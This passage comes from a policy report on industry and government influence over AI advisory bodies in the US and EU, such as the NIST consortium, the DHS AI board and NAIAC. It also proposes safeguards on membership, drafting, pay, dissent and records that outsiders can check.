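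Members do research with NIST and do not vote on recommendations, but companies may still gain influence by helping to draft standards. One current group writes "zero drafts", early versions of standards that go to the private bodies responsible for finishing them. A company in that group can help choose the tests that customers or regulators later use to judge its products.

### New terms for members

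In March 2025 NIST sent members a new agreement. According to EMEA Tribune's *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*, a repost of a WIRED report, the agreement dropped "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills NIST expected of members and asked them to prioritise "reducing ideological bias". It also removed work on labelling AI-generated content and tracing its origin.

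Stella Biderman, who ran the non-profit member EleutherAI, said the changes came "straight from the White House" and that it was no surprise the institute had to rewrite its plan to survive. Another researcher criticised the changes only anonymously, for fear of reprisal. These accounts suggest political steering by the new administration rather than pressure from companies, although some companies may have welcomed the result.

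The new wording seems to have changed the research less than critics feared. FedScoop reported that NIST renamed the group the NIST AI Consortium in May 2026 and turned its focus to measurement, innovation and adoption, following a recommendation in the administration's AI Action Plan. But NIST also restarted the group on chemical and biological security, and another group is looking for ways to reduce misinformation from language models. PolicyRisk's *NIST Rebrands AI Safety Group and Opens Doors Wider* lists authenticating digital content among the new focus areas, which is close to a subject the 2025 agreement had removed.

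The interruption may have done more damage. In December 2024 NIST expected to take new applications in 2025, but it did not reopen the consortium until May 2026. NIST's July 2026 *AI Consortium FAQs* says activities should "resume in earnest" in August, twenty months after the first plenary. AI developers released several generations of models in that time.

Membership has also fallen by more than a third. On 20 October 2026, NIST's list had 190 entries: 99 companies, 14 industry bodies, 44 university entries, 31 non-profits and research institutes, and two public bodies. A few universities appear twice, so the true industry share is slightly higher than the table shows. The companies range from OpenAI to the farm equipment maker Deere.

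Several groups on the first list, which NIST (2024) published that February, are missing from the latest one. They include a technology institute run by the AFL-CIO union federation, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, the Latino civil rights group UnidosUS, and EleutherAI. Companies such as Bank of America, Visa and Databricks are also missing, while the defence contractors Boeing, Lockheed Martin and RTX have been added. NIST has not explained the individual changes. Existing members had to sign an amendment. Some may have rejected the new terms, and others may not have finished the paperwork, since NIST was still handling corrections in late July.

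Those who stayed have little freedom to discuss the consortium in public, although NIST promised in 2023 that the work would be "open and transparent". The amended agreement limits members to a short approved statement and requires them to send any planned opinion article to NIST for clearance. These restrictions go well beyond advertising. NIST has a fair reason to stop companies from advertising its endorsement, and the approved statement includes a disclaimer that it does not endorse products. But a member who wrote something like Sam Liccardo's public letter about the FCC's broadband committee, which is one of the best records of how that committee worked, would risk breaching the agreement.

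### The chief executives' board

The Department of Homeland Security announced its Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board in April 2024. The board was to advise the department, infrastructure operators and the public on using AI safely in services such as transport, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *New DHS Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board tags public/private sectors* (2024).

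The US Department of Homeland Security's AI safety and security advisory board had 22 members, of whom 13 were company chief executives, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Sundar Pichai of Alphabet (Lincoln Daily News, *US Homeland Security names AI safety, security advisory board*). Three were public officials. The other six came from civil rights groups, universities and similar organisations, and included Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology and Fei-Fei Li of Stanford (The National CIO Review, *Prominent Tech Execs Named to New Federal AI Safety Board*). Chief executives made up 59 per cent of the board, or 68 per cent if the public officials are excluded.

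Ten of the 13 ran technology companies. The other three ran Delta Air Lines, the oil company Occidental Petroleum and the defence contractor Northrop Grumman. These three companies buy technology and may want their suppliers held responsible when it fails.

The board's main product was a voluntary framework, which the department published in November 2024. The framework divides responsibility for safe AI among cloud companies, model developers, infrastructure operators and others, so chief executives helped decide what their own companies should be responsible for. They also knew what their companies could deliver, and the framework needed their support to have any effect because it was voluntary.

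The board lasted less than a year. On 20 January 2025, the day Donald Trump returned to office, the department's acting secretary dismissed every member of its advisory committees in a memo seen by Reuters, citing a commitment to ending the "misuse of resources". *DHS Axes All Advisory Committee Members* (2025), a blog post by a former adviser to the department, predicted that the new committees would tell officials what they wanted to hear.

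In a letter published by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2025), a senator accepted that every president has a right to choose advisers but objected to dismissing them with no replacements ready. The senator asked the department to reinstate the dismissed advisers or quickly appoint qualified people. This distinction is sensible because a new government has no duty to keep its predecessor's advisers, but it loses their knowledge if nobody takes over the work.

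The Department of Homeland Security's *Notice of Termination of Discretionary Federal Advisory Committees* (2025) abolished the AI board from 7 March, along with seven other bodies, including both committees the blog's author had advised. The notice cited an executive order on reducing the federal bureaucracy. Nothing depended on the AI board's approval, whereas insurance coverage depends on the vaccine committee's recommendations, which may be why Robert F. Kennedy Jr. later appointed new members to that committee instead of abolishing it.

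### A committee Congress created

The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 gives the National AI Advisory Committee more protection by requiring the commerce secretary to maintain it and exempting it from the rule that ends most federal advisory committees after two years. Because the committee advises the president, the Federal Advisory Committee Act also requires a response to its public recommendations.

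NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce Appoints 27 Members to National AI Advisory Committee* announced the committee's first members. Twelve worked for companies, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and Anthropic, and one led a software trade association. Seven came from universities and seven from non-profit or labour organisations. Industry therefore had slightly less than half the seats, a smaller share than on the Homeland Security board.

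The committee's first annual report set out 14 objectives and 24 actions for the White House, according to its own summary (NAIAC (2024)). These totals do not show whether the White House followed the advice. The committee later published recommendations on subjects such as AI safety and field tests of police AI tools, listed in NIST's *NAIAC* (2025). FedScoop reported that in January 2025 the committee approved ten priorities for the incoming administration and presented them as a way to advance American leadership and competitiveness. Advisers who want an administration to listen have a reason to frame their advice in terms it favors.

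The law does much more to keep the committee in existence than to keep it active. NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee Charter* (2024) allows between 9 and 35 members, who serve at the commerce secretary's discretion. An official controls the meetings and agenda, as on other federal committees. Members are unpaid but can claim travel expenses. NIST budgets about $750,000 a year and two full-time staff for the committee.

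The charter calls for at least two meetings a year, but on 22 July 2026 the committee's web page, NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC)*, listed no upcoming meetings. Anyone who wanted the members' names had to email NIST. The page also said that members might be asked for advice on the AI Action Plan, so the administration may still use them. But officials who are content to do without advice can leave the committee idle without asking Congress to repeal anything.

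### Influence through access to models

AI safety institutes have usually had to ask companies to cooperate, whereas the FDA can demand evidence before it approves a drug. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the US institute access to major new models (NIST, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*). Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026, according to Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*.

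These agreements give a company ways to influence an institute without holding a seat on any advisory body. If access is voluntary, the company can negotiate how early testers see a model, how long they have, and whether they get a version without its usual safeguards. If one developer allows six weeks of testing and another allows one, the institute may find fewer problems in the second model because it had less time. Readers would then think the second model safer unless the institute also published the test conditions. Testers who will need access to a company's next model also have a reason to be lenient about the current one.

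Companies also have reasons to keep giving access. Five large developers have signed up, so one that withdrew would attract attention, and testing can reveal flaws that a company would rather fix before release. The announcements don't show whether any company has used access to get a more favorable report. To find out, researchers would need to compare the institute's published results with the terms on which it tested each model.

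Giving government testers access to models has also become less voluntary in practice. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the Trump administration's current approach as in effect requiring approval before a company releases an advanced model. A company that needs this approval can't easily refuse the government's testers.

The largest companies can also reach people above the institute. In September 2026 the White House announced an accord with the industry, and Vice President JD Vance praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). Days later, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force". He had met the leaders of the largest AI companies the week before (CBS News, 2026, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). The members named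 at the time were all officials: Vance, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, who leads the force (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

The meeting is evidence of access, but not of influence on what the force does. The force has since given developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. This requirement does not obviously favour developers, although it lets them choose their own auditors.

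### What the bills in Congress would change

Three major bills on frontier AI were before Congress in early December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. Hashim and colleagues mention no advisory committee in their comparison of the three. A short comparison could leave one out, but a standing body of outside advisers is evidently not central to any of the bills.

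Two of the bills, Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would give outsiders a different role by relying on independent verification organisations to evaluate models. Under the MONITOR Act, a company would also need approval before releasing a model, so a verifier's findings could matter far more than an advisory committee's opinion. Who accredits and pays these organisations would then be at least as important as who sits on a committee.

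The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, which would avoid relying on verifiers paid by the companies they assess. But officials who work beside a company's engineers for years may come to share their outlook, much as Richard Olney expected of the railway regulator in 1892.

The draft would also let CAISI require developers to set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow. The centre would no longer depend on companies' goodwill, and companies would have much more reason to care who advises it. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start. If Congress passed the draft without providing for advisers, the commerce secretary could still appoint some, but a successor could dismiss them as quickly as the Department of Homeland Security dismissed its own advisers.

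## What the cases share and what follows for AI forums

Across the cases, there is clearer evidence of officials steering advisory bodies through appointments and agendas than of companies buying members' votes. The table grades the evidence for each of the five channels of influence. "Strong" means votes, drafts or official documents show someone using the channel. "Moderate" means the evidence rests on one side's credible account or on indirect inference, and "weak" means the evidence shows only an opportunity to use the channel. The grades do not measure whether the public suffered.

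| Case | Choice of members | Agenda | Time and money | Information and drafting | Freedom to ignore advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA drug committees | Moderate: slight bias among members tied only to the sponsor | Strong: members told to set aside one aducanumab trial | Strong: sponsors flew in public speakers | Weak: sponsors present their own evidence | Strong: FDA approved aducanumab against the vote |
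| FDA compounding committee | Strong: new appointees probably decided the result | Moderate: questions left out common uses | None found | Strong: staff papers opposed all seven peptides, but lost six votes | None found: policy matched the votes |
| FCC broadband committee | Strong: cities held at most 3 of 30 seats | Strong: tasks all concerned government rules | Moderate: one city official attended over 80 meetings | Moderate: a city official said AT&T rewrote a draft | Strong: FCC limited fees without agreed advice |
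| Commission finance groups | Strong: industry majority, some members mislabelled as independent | Strong: mandate anticipated the advice on supervision | Weak: most members unpaid | Weak: few outsiders knew the technical subjects | Strong: law on rating agencies despite a warning |
| ESMA, FCA and SEC bodies | Strong: SEC left required seats empty | None found | Weak: pay and budgets vary | None found | Strong: SEC rejected or postponed much advice |
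| Privacy groups and talks | Strong: Commission sought commitment to the data retention law | Strong: the same call discouraged doubts about that law | Moderate: industry made up 75% of one open meeting | Weak: companies hold figures on privacy requests | Not tested |
| EU AI ethics group and code | Weak: industry held 46% of the ethics group | Weak: one group covered both investment and ethics | Moderate: small groups had one or two people for the code | Strong: providers had separate workshops with drafters | Moderate: two members said the Commission ignored the group |
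| EU Advisory Forum and Scientific Panel | Weak: rules allow some ties to providers | Weak: Forum gives formal opinions only on request | Weak: Forum members unpaid | Weak: AI Office helps run the Panel's secretariat | Weak: no duty to answer the Forum |
| US AI bodies | Strong: government dismissed a whole board | Strong: NIST rewrote the consortium's aims | Weak: consortium sought technical contributions | Weak: testers rely on companies for models | Weak: only the president's committee is owed a response |

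Officials made nearly all of these appointments, so the important question is whose preferences they followed. In the disputes over peptides, broadband and data retention, officials had made clear what they wanted before the members met, which suggests stacking. In the finance groups, officials may have shared the industry's outlook or simply needed its knowledge.

The task also affects which channel of influence is worth using. When a committee votes on one product, a few seats can turn a no into a yes. Broad policy advice is usually a long text that members settle by discussion, so whoever writes the draft may matter more than any single voter. Influence on a text is also harder to measure. Researchers can recount an FDA vote without the members who had conflicts of interest, but they can't remove those members' influence from a report.

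A member who represents a group has an obvious interest, but an individual expert's interest may be hidden. Conflict-of-interest rules do little when officials choose an unpaid expert because they agree with the expert's opinion.

These cases probably make the problems look more common than they are, because journalists and campaigners investigate committees that cause trouble. Studies of many committees give a fairer picture.

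### Evidence from many US committees

*Outside Advisers Inside Agencies* (Feinstein and Hemel 2020), the most thorough of these studies, found that committee members' politics follow the president's. It used campaign donations to estimate the politics of a random sample of 2,500 people from the 334,248 who served on federal committees between fiscal years 1997 and 2017. A change of president equivalent to replacing Barack Obama with George W. Bush made new appointees about 0.61 points more conservative, where one point is one standard deviation among donors. That is almost the distance between Susan Collins, a moderate Republican senator, and a former chair of the Democratic National Committee.

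Members' politics did not appear to follow those of the current Congress or the Congress that created the committee. But only 1,081 of the 2,500 members had made enough donations to get a score, and the others may be less partisan. The score also can't distinguish a conservative professor from a conservative executive, so the result provides evidence about political steering but little about industry influence.

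Feinstein and Hemel also compared sixteen departments and found that agency heads were more likely to set up and convene policy committees where career staff disagreed with the president. This finding fits the peptide dispute, but it is a correlation, and the measure of staff opinion came from a single survey in 2007 and 2008.

They added four case studies. In two, political appointees used a committee to overcome staff opposition, and in a third, staff defeated the committee's reforms. The fourth, on the Environmental Protection Agency's clean air committee, was unresolved when they wrote. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Science at the Table*, the agency's acting head dismissed all of that committee's members in January 2025.

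Officials may also create committees for a more ordinary reason, to get expertise more cheaply. Doherty (2013), who studied committees that agencies created or renewed between 2001 and 2011, argues that department heads do this in technical fields. The rival explanation is that they want to control staff who disagree with them. An official can have both motives, since one who distrusts the staff will also want another source of expertise.

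In an influential 2001 study, Steven Balla and John Wright argued that Congress writes membership rules for advisory bodies so that the groups behind a law keep a say in how agencies apply it. Their main example was a council on drinking water with five seats for the general public, five for state and local water agencies, and five for private organisations active in the field. Appointments from 1995 to 1997 broadly matched the range of interests that had debated the law.

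This does not necessarily contradict Feinstein and Hemel, because Congress can set the categories while the president's officials pick sympathetic people within them. One later appointee to the council, apparently in a seat for the general public, was the general counsel of a cast iron manufacturer that had faced several prosecutions for environmental offences. Balla and Wright's theory also covers only committees that Congress requires by statute, which made up 58 per cent of the total in fiscal year 2023, according to Stuessy and Marchsteiner.

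In *Closure and Capture in Federal Advisory Committees*, Karty (2002) looked more directly for improper influence by special interests, comparing which interest groups sat on a committee, who had authorised it, and whether it met in private. The problem was worst in committees that Congress and agencies had created jointly, especially some in the agriculture and commerce departments. But Karty warned that this finding might hold only for the previous six years, when the number of closed meetings had tripled. A closed meeting also gives special interests an opportunity for improper influence, but does not show that they used it.

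*Influence and information in U.S. bureaucracy*, a doctoral thesis (Karty, 2001), describes the result on joint committees as weak. It also reports a survey in which balanced membership strongly improved committees' effectiveness, while openness reduced it somewhat. Karty's explanation is that officials tend to dismiss advice from an interested party as cheap talk, meaning claims the speaker loses nothing by making. They have more reason to believe a claim if people with opposing interests accept it.

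More recent evidence on AI comes from public comments, which anyone can send to an agency. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,664 substantive comments on 40 US proposals and requests for information. Among comments of equal length, those from universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as those from businesses. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate businesses did.

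The citation counts suggest that companies do not simply overwhelm regulators with technical evidence. But companies may rely on unpublished test results, which the counts would miss, and they can also lobby officials in private. Trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of individual businesses, so companies may leave some of the detailed argument to the associations.

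None of these studies tests whether regulators' decisions moved away from the public interest, so none can establish capture. They support the narrower conclusion that the appointing authority has a large, measurable effect on who gives advice.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026), citing earlier work by Thomas Metcalf, lists three features of AI that make an industry prone to capture: fast innovation, companies that know more than their regulators, and concentrated resources. A few companies hold the most capable models and most of the results from testing them, much as a drug company holds its trial data. An adviser who has never seen inside such a company may struggle to know which questions to ask.

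The technology can also change within a committee's term. Members of the EU's Scientific Panel serve for two years, during which a developer may release several generations of models. People who work with the newest models have an advantage in committee discussions, and many of them work for the developers. Drug committees have less of this problem because a drug stays the same between the trial and the vote.

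Many AI experts have worked for AI companies or taken research money from them. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews with policy experts in January and February 2024. In ten of them, experts named academic capture, in which companies influence researchers who then influence policy. Agenda-setting came up in 15. The interviewers had shown people a list of possible channels of influence, which may have raised these counts, and had not approached anyone working for a developer of general-purpose models.

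Most of those experts were worried about industry influence but did not think it had already captured US AI policy. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) takes a more alarmed view and describes AI companies' influence as a growing threat to the rule of law.

Donations make ties harder to classify. A donor who made a fortune from an AI company might fund both a university centre and a campaign group. The two would count as separate voices, although both might hesitate to offend the donor. Patient groups that take drug company money raise a similar problem on FDA committees.

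AI advisers differ most from drug advisers in what they have to judge. An FDA committee considers a product for a stated use, and trials measure whether patients improved. A general-purpose model has many uses, and people disagree about what regulation is for. The experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed named 14 goals, including preventing harm, innovation and privacy. Without an agreed standard, it is much harder to show that advice has moved policy away from the public interest.

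Governments also want different things from AI companies than from drug companies. The American AI centre is meant to promote wider adoption of American AI, so advisers who recommend lighter rules to it may be following the industry's wishes or the government's own economic policy, and their advice would read the same either way.

As governments gain the power to demand information, they should depend less on companies, though officials will still need people who can interpret what they receive. The American finding about presidents may not apply in Brussels, where national governments won quotas that limited the Commission's choice of Panel members.

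### Who sits and how to classify them

Governments could limit stacking by asking leading research institutions for names and appointing members from that list, as *Political Problems Facing Governments in Using Scientific Advice* (2008) suggests. There is strong evidence that selection matters, but little evidence that this remedy works. It would slow appointments, and the institutions may receive money from AI companies.

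Outside nomination would also achieve little if officials could dismiss the nominees at will. Under the US rules in eCFR's *Federal Advisory Committee Management* (2025), members serve at the pleasure of whoever appointed them, unless a statute or directive provides otherwise. Fixed terms would protect them better. The main objection is that an elected government can reasonably want advisers who share its aims. Staggered terms are a compromise, because a new government could replace, say, a third of the members each year.

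The case for classifying members by who pays them is stronger. Official labels such as "academic", "non-profit" and "general public" have all covered people with commercial interests. An AI forum could list each member's employer and any large income or grants from AI providers, companies that use AI, testing organisations and major donors. Officials would have to spend time checking these declarations, and members would lose some privacy. One small grant might also make an independent professor look like an industry adviser, but publishing the amount in broad bands would reduce that risk.

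### Who sets the agenda and writes the text

An AI forum could let a fixed fraction of its members, perhaps a quarter, add an item to the agenda. Little evidence supports this. ESMA's stakeholder group prompted an investigation by proposing it, but nobody has shown that this changed a rule. Officials would have to spend time on the added items. Companies with many staff might use the right most often, so a forum could limit each category of member to one item per meeting.

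Members would still need some control over how officials word a question, as the FDA's leading question about aducanumab showed. A forum could publish its own version of the question beside the official one with almost no extra work.

The best-supported safeguard for drafting is to publish each version and name whoever proposed the main changes. Successive drafts of the EU's AI code let outsiders see which provisions became weaker or stricter, but not which private conversations caused the changes. Publishing names would slow the work and might make participants less willing to compromise. Even if only a company's engineers know whether a proposed test is feasible, they could explain that in a signed comment without writing the rule.

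Working groups need the same treatment as the full forum. US rules apply open-meeting requirements to a subcommittee if the parent committee will adopt its advice without further deliberation. An agency can avoid these requirements by having the parent committee discuss the text, even if members have little time left to change it.

### What a hundred hours costs

Suppose a forum's meetings take 100 hours a year. A campaign group with one policy officer, who works 1,600 hours a year, would spend about 6 per cent of its policy time on them. A company with twenty such officers has 32,000 hours of policy time, so the same meetings would take about 0.3 per cent. If each hour of meetings also needs an hour of reading, the shares double to about 12 and 0.6 per cent.

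The table assumes that the 100 hours consist of 20 hours of full meetings and 20 hours for each of four working groups. It leaves out reading time.

| Arrangement | Hours for the small group | Share of its year | Share of the company's year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 100 | 6.3% | 0.3% |
| Payment that covers a temporary replacement | 100 | 6.3%, but the replacement restores all 100 hours | 0.3% |
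| Two working groups instead of four | 60 | 3.8% | 0.2% |
| Five small groups share one person for the working groups | 36 | 2.3% | 0.3% |

Payment would cost fairly little. The Commission's rules for expert groups already allow up to €450 a day for some members in exceptional cases. At that rate, 100 hours (12.5 days) would cost €5,625, and paying all 36 organisations registered as non-profits on the EU's Advisory Forum would cost about €200,000 a year. But a small organisation may find it hard to hire a specialist for twelve days, so a grant that it could combine with other income would be better.

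There is little direct evidence that payment changes the advice a forum gives. The argument for payment is that people cannot object to a draft they have no time to read. But groups paid by a regulator may become reluctant to criticise it. An independent fund would reduce that risk, and Wei and colleagues recommend independent funding for AI policy work more generally.

Having fewer working groups helps everyone, but it leaves the company with the same twentyfold advantage in staff. It also puts more subjects into each group, so specialists may have to sit through discussions that don't concern them. Sharing a representative saves the small groups more time. In the example, each group spends 20 hours at the full meetings and contributes 16 hours to the shared post. But a disability organisation and a consumer association may want different things, and one person cannot always speak for both.

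Short notice gives organizations with more resources a greater advantage. Since December 2025, US agencies have been required to give only seven days' notice of committee meetings, down from fifteen. A company with twenty officers can probably still find someone free to attend.

### Recording dissent and answering advice

A forum that records dissent makes agreement more informative. If campaigners could have attached an objection to a text but chose not to, officials have more reason to believe that both sides find it acceptable. This extends Karty's argument about cheap talk. Published dissents at the SEC show that the method is workable, but the evidence that they change decisions is weak.

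A short statement of reasons should be enough to register a dissent, so that small groups can manage the work. Companies can also dissent, and a text with ten dissents may give officials an excuse to do whatever they already wanted. Researchers who depend on industry grants might hesitate to sign a dissent. A forum could publish the number and category of dissenters and let individuals withhold their names, but readers would then find it harder to check for conflicts of interest.

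A duty to respond to advice has somewhat better support, mainly from the SEC's change to its crowdfunding limits. The SEC's duty to answer "promptly" proved too vague, and a reply that took years might concern AI models that were no longer used. An AI forum could therefore set a 90-day limit, after which the regulator would have to publish either an answer or a reason for the delay.

Replying to advice takes staff time, so officials might ask for less of it. A reply can also be a formality. Tran and colleagues describe a study of 854 federal rules in which Love found that about two-thirds of agencies' citations to public comments came with no change to the binding text. Love argues that agencies cite comments partly to protect themselves in court.

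The legal scholar Adrian Vermeule has proposed a much stricter duty, which Feinstein and Hemel summarise. An agency could reject an expert panel's findings only if it had a reason to doubt the panel's reliability, such as a lack of diversity among its members. That would make advice harder to ignore, but it would also make stacking the panel more rewarding, since whoever picked the members would largely control the findings. Requiring the agency only to explain why it rejected the findings carries less of this risk.

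### Records that outsiders can check

Researchers, journalists and the public can look for early signs of capture without attending meetings. Each sign in the table could also have an innocent explanation, so finding one is only a reason to investigate further.

| Record | What to look for | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| First drafts and file histories | People from one category write most of the text | They have the necessary technical knowledge |
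| Proposed and final amendments | Companies win changes to legal duties while others win only changes to wording | The companies offered better evidence |
| Minutes and working-group call lists | Attendance by unpaid members falls once drafting begins | Several groups send one shared delegate |
| Agenda requests | Officials repeatedly refuse items from one side | Another body is already handling the subject |
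| Recommendations and replies | Advice that would cost companies money waits longest for an answer | It needs more legal work |

Some of this information should already be public. Current US rules require minutes to list everyone present, describe each matter discussed and include copies of the papers the committee received. The chair must certify the minutes within 90 days. Preparatory meetings and most subcommittees are exempt, so a researcher studying them may have to rely on freedom-of-information requests or on members who kept their own notes.

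Researchers should count attendance by member category at each stage. If non-commercial members filled 40 per cent of the seats at full meetings but only 10 per cent in the working groups, the official seat share would misrepresent who wrote the advice. Researchers should also count hours, since an attendance list may not distinguish someone who joined a call for ten minutes from someone who stayed all day.

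Acceptance rates for amendments can mislead in a similar way. Suppose companies propose 200 changes and get 100, while campaign groups propose 20 and get 10. Both succeed 50 per cent of the time, but companies have made ten times as many changes to the text. That count may still exaggerate the companies' influence if 95 of their 100 changes corrected cross-references. A useful comparison covers only amendments that add, remove or weaken a duty.

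To study unanswered advice, a researcher could record when the body sent each recommendation, when the regulator replied, and whether following the advice would raise or lower companies' costs. If officials had answered nine of ten recommendations that would save companies money but only three of ten that would cost them money, the difference would deserve an explanation. With only twenty recommendations, a few difficult subjects could account for much of it, so the researcher would then read the officials' correspondence about the seven unanswered recommendations that would cost companies money.
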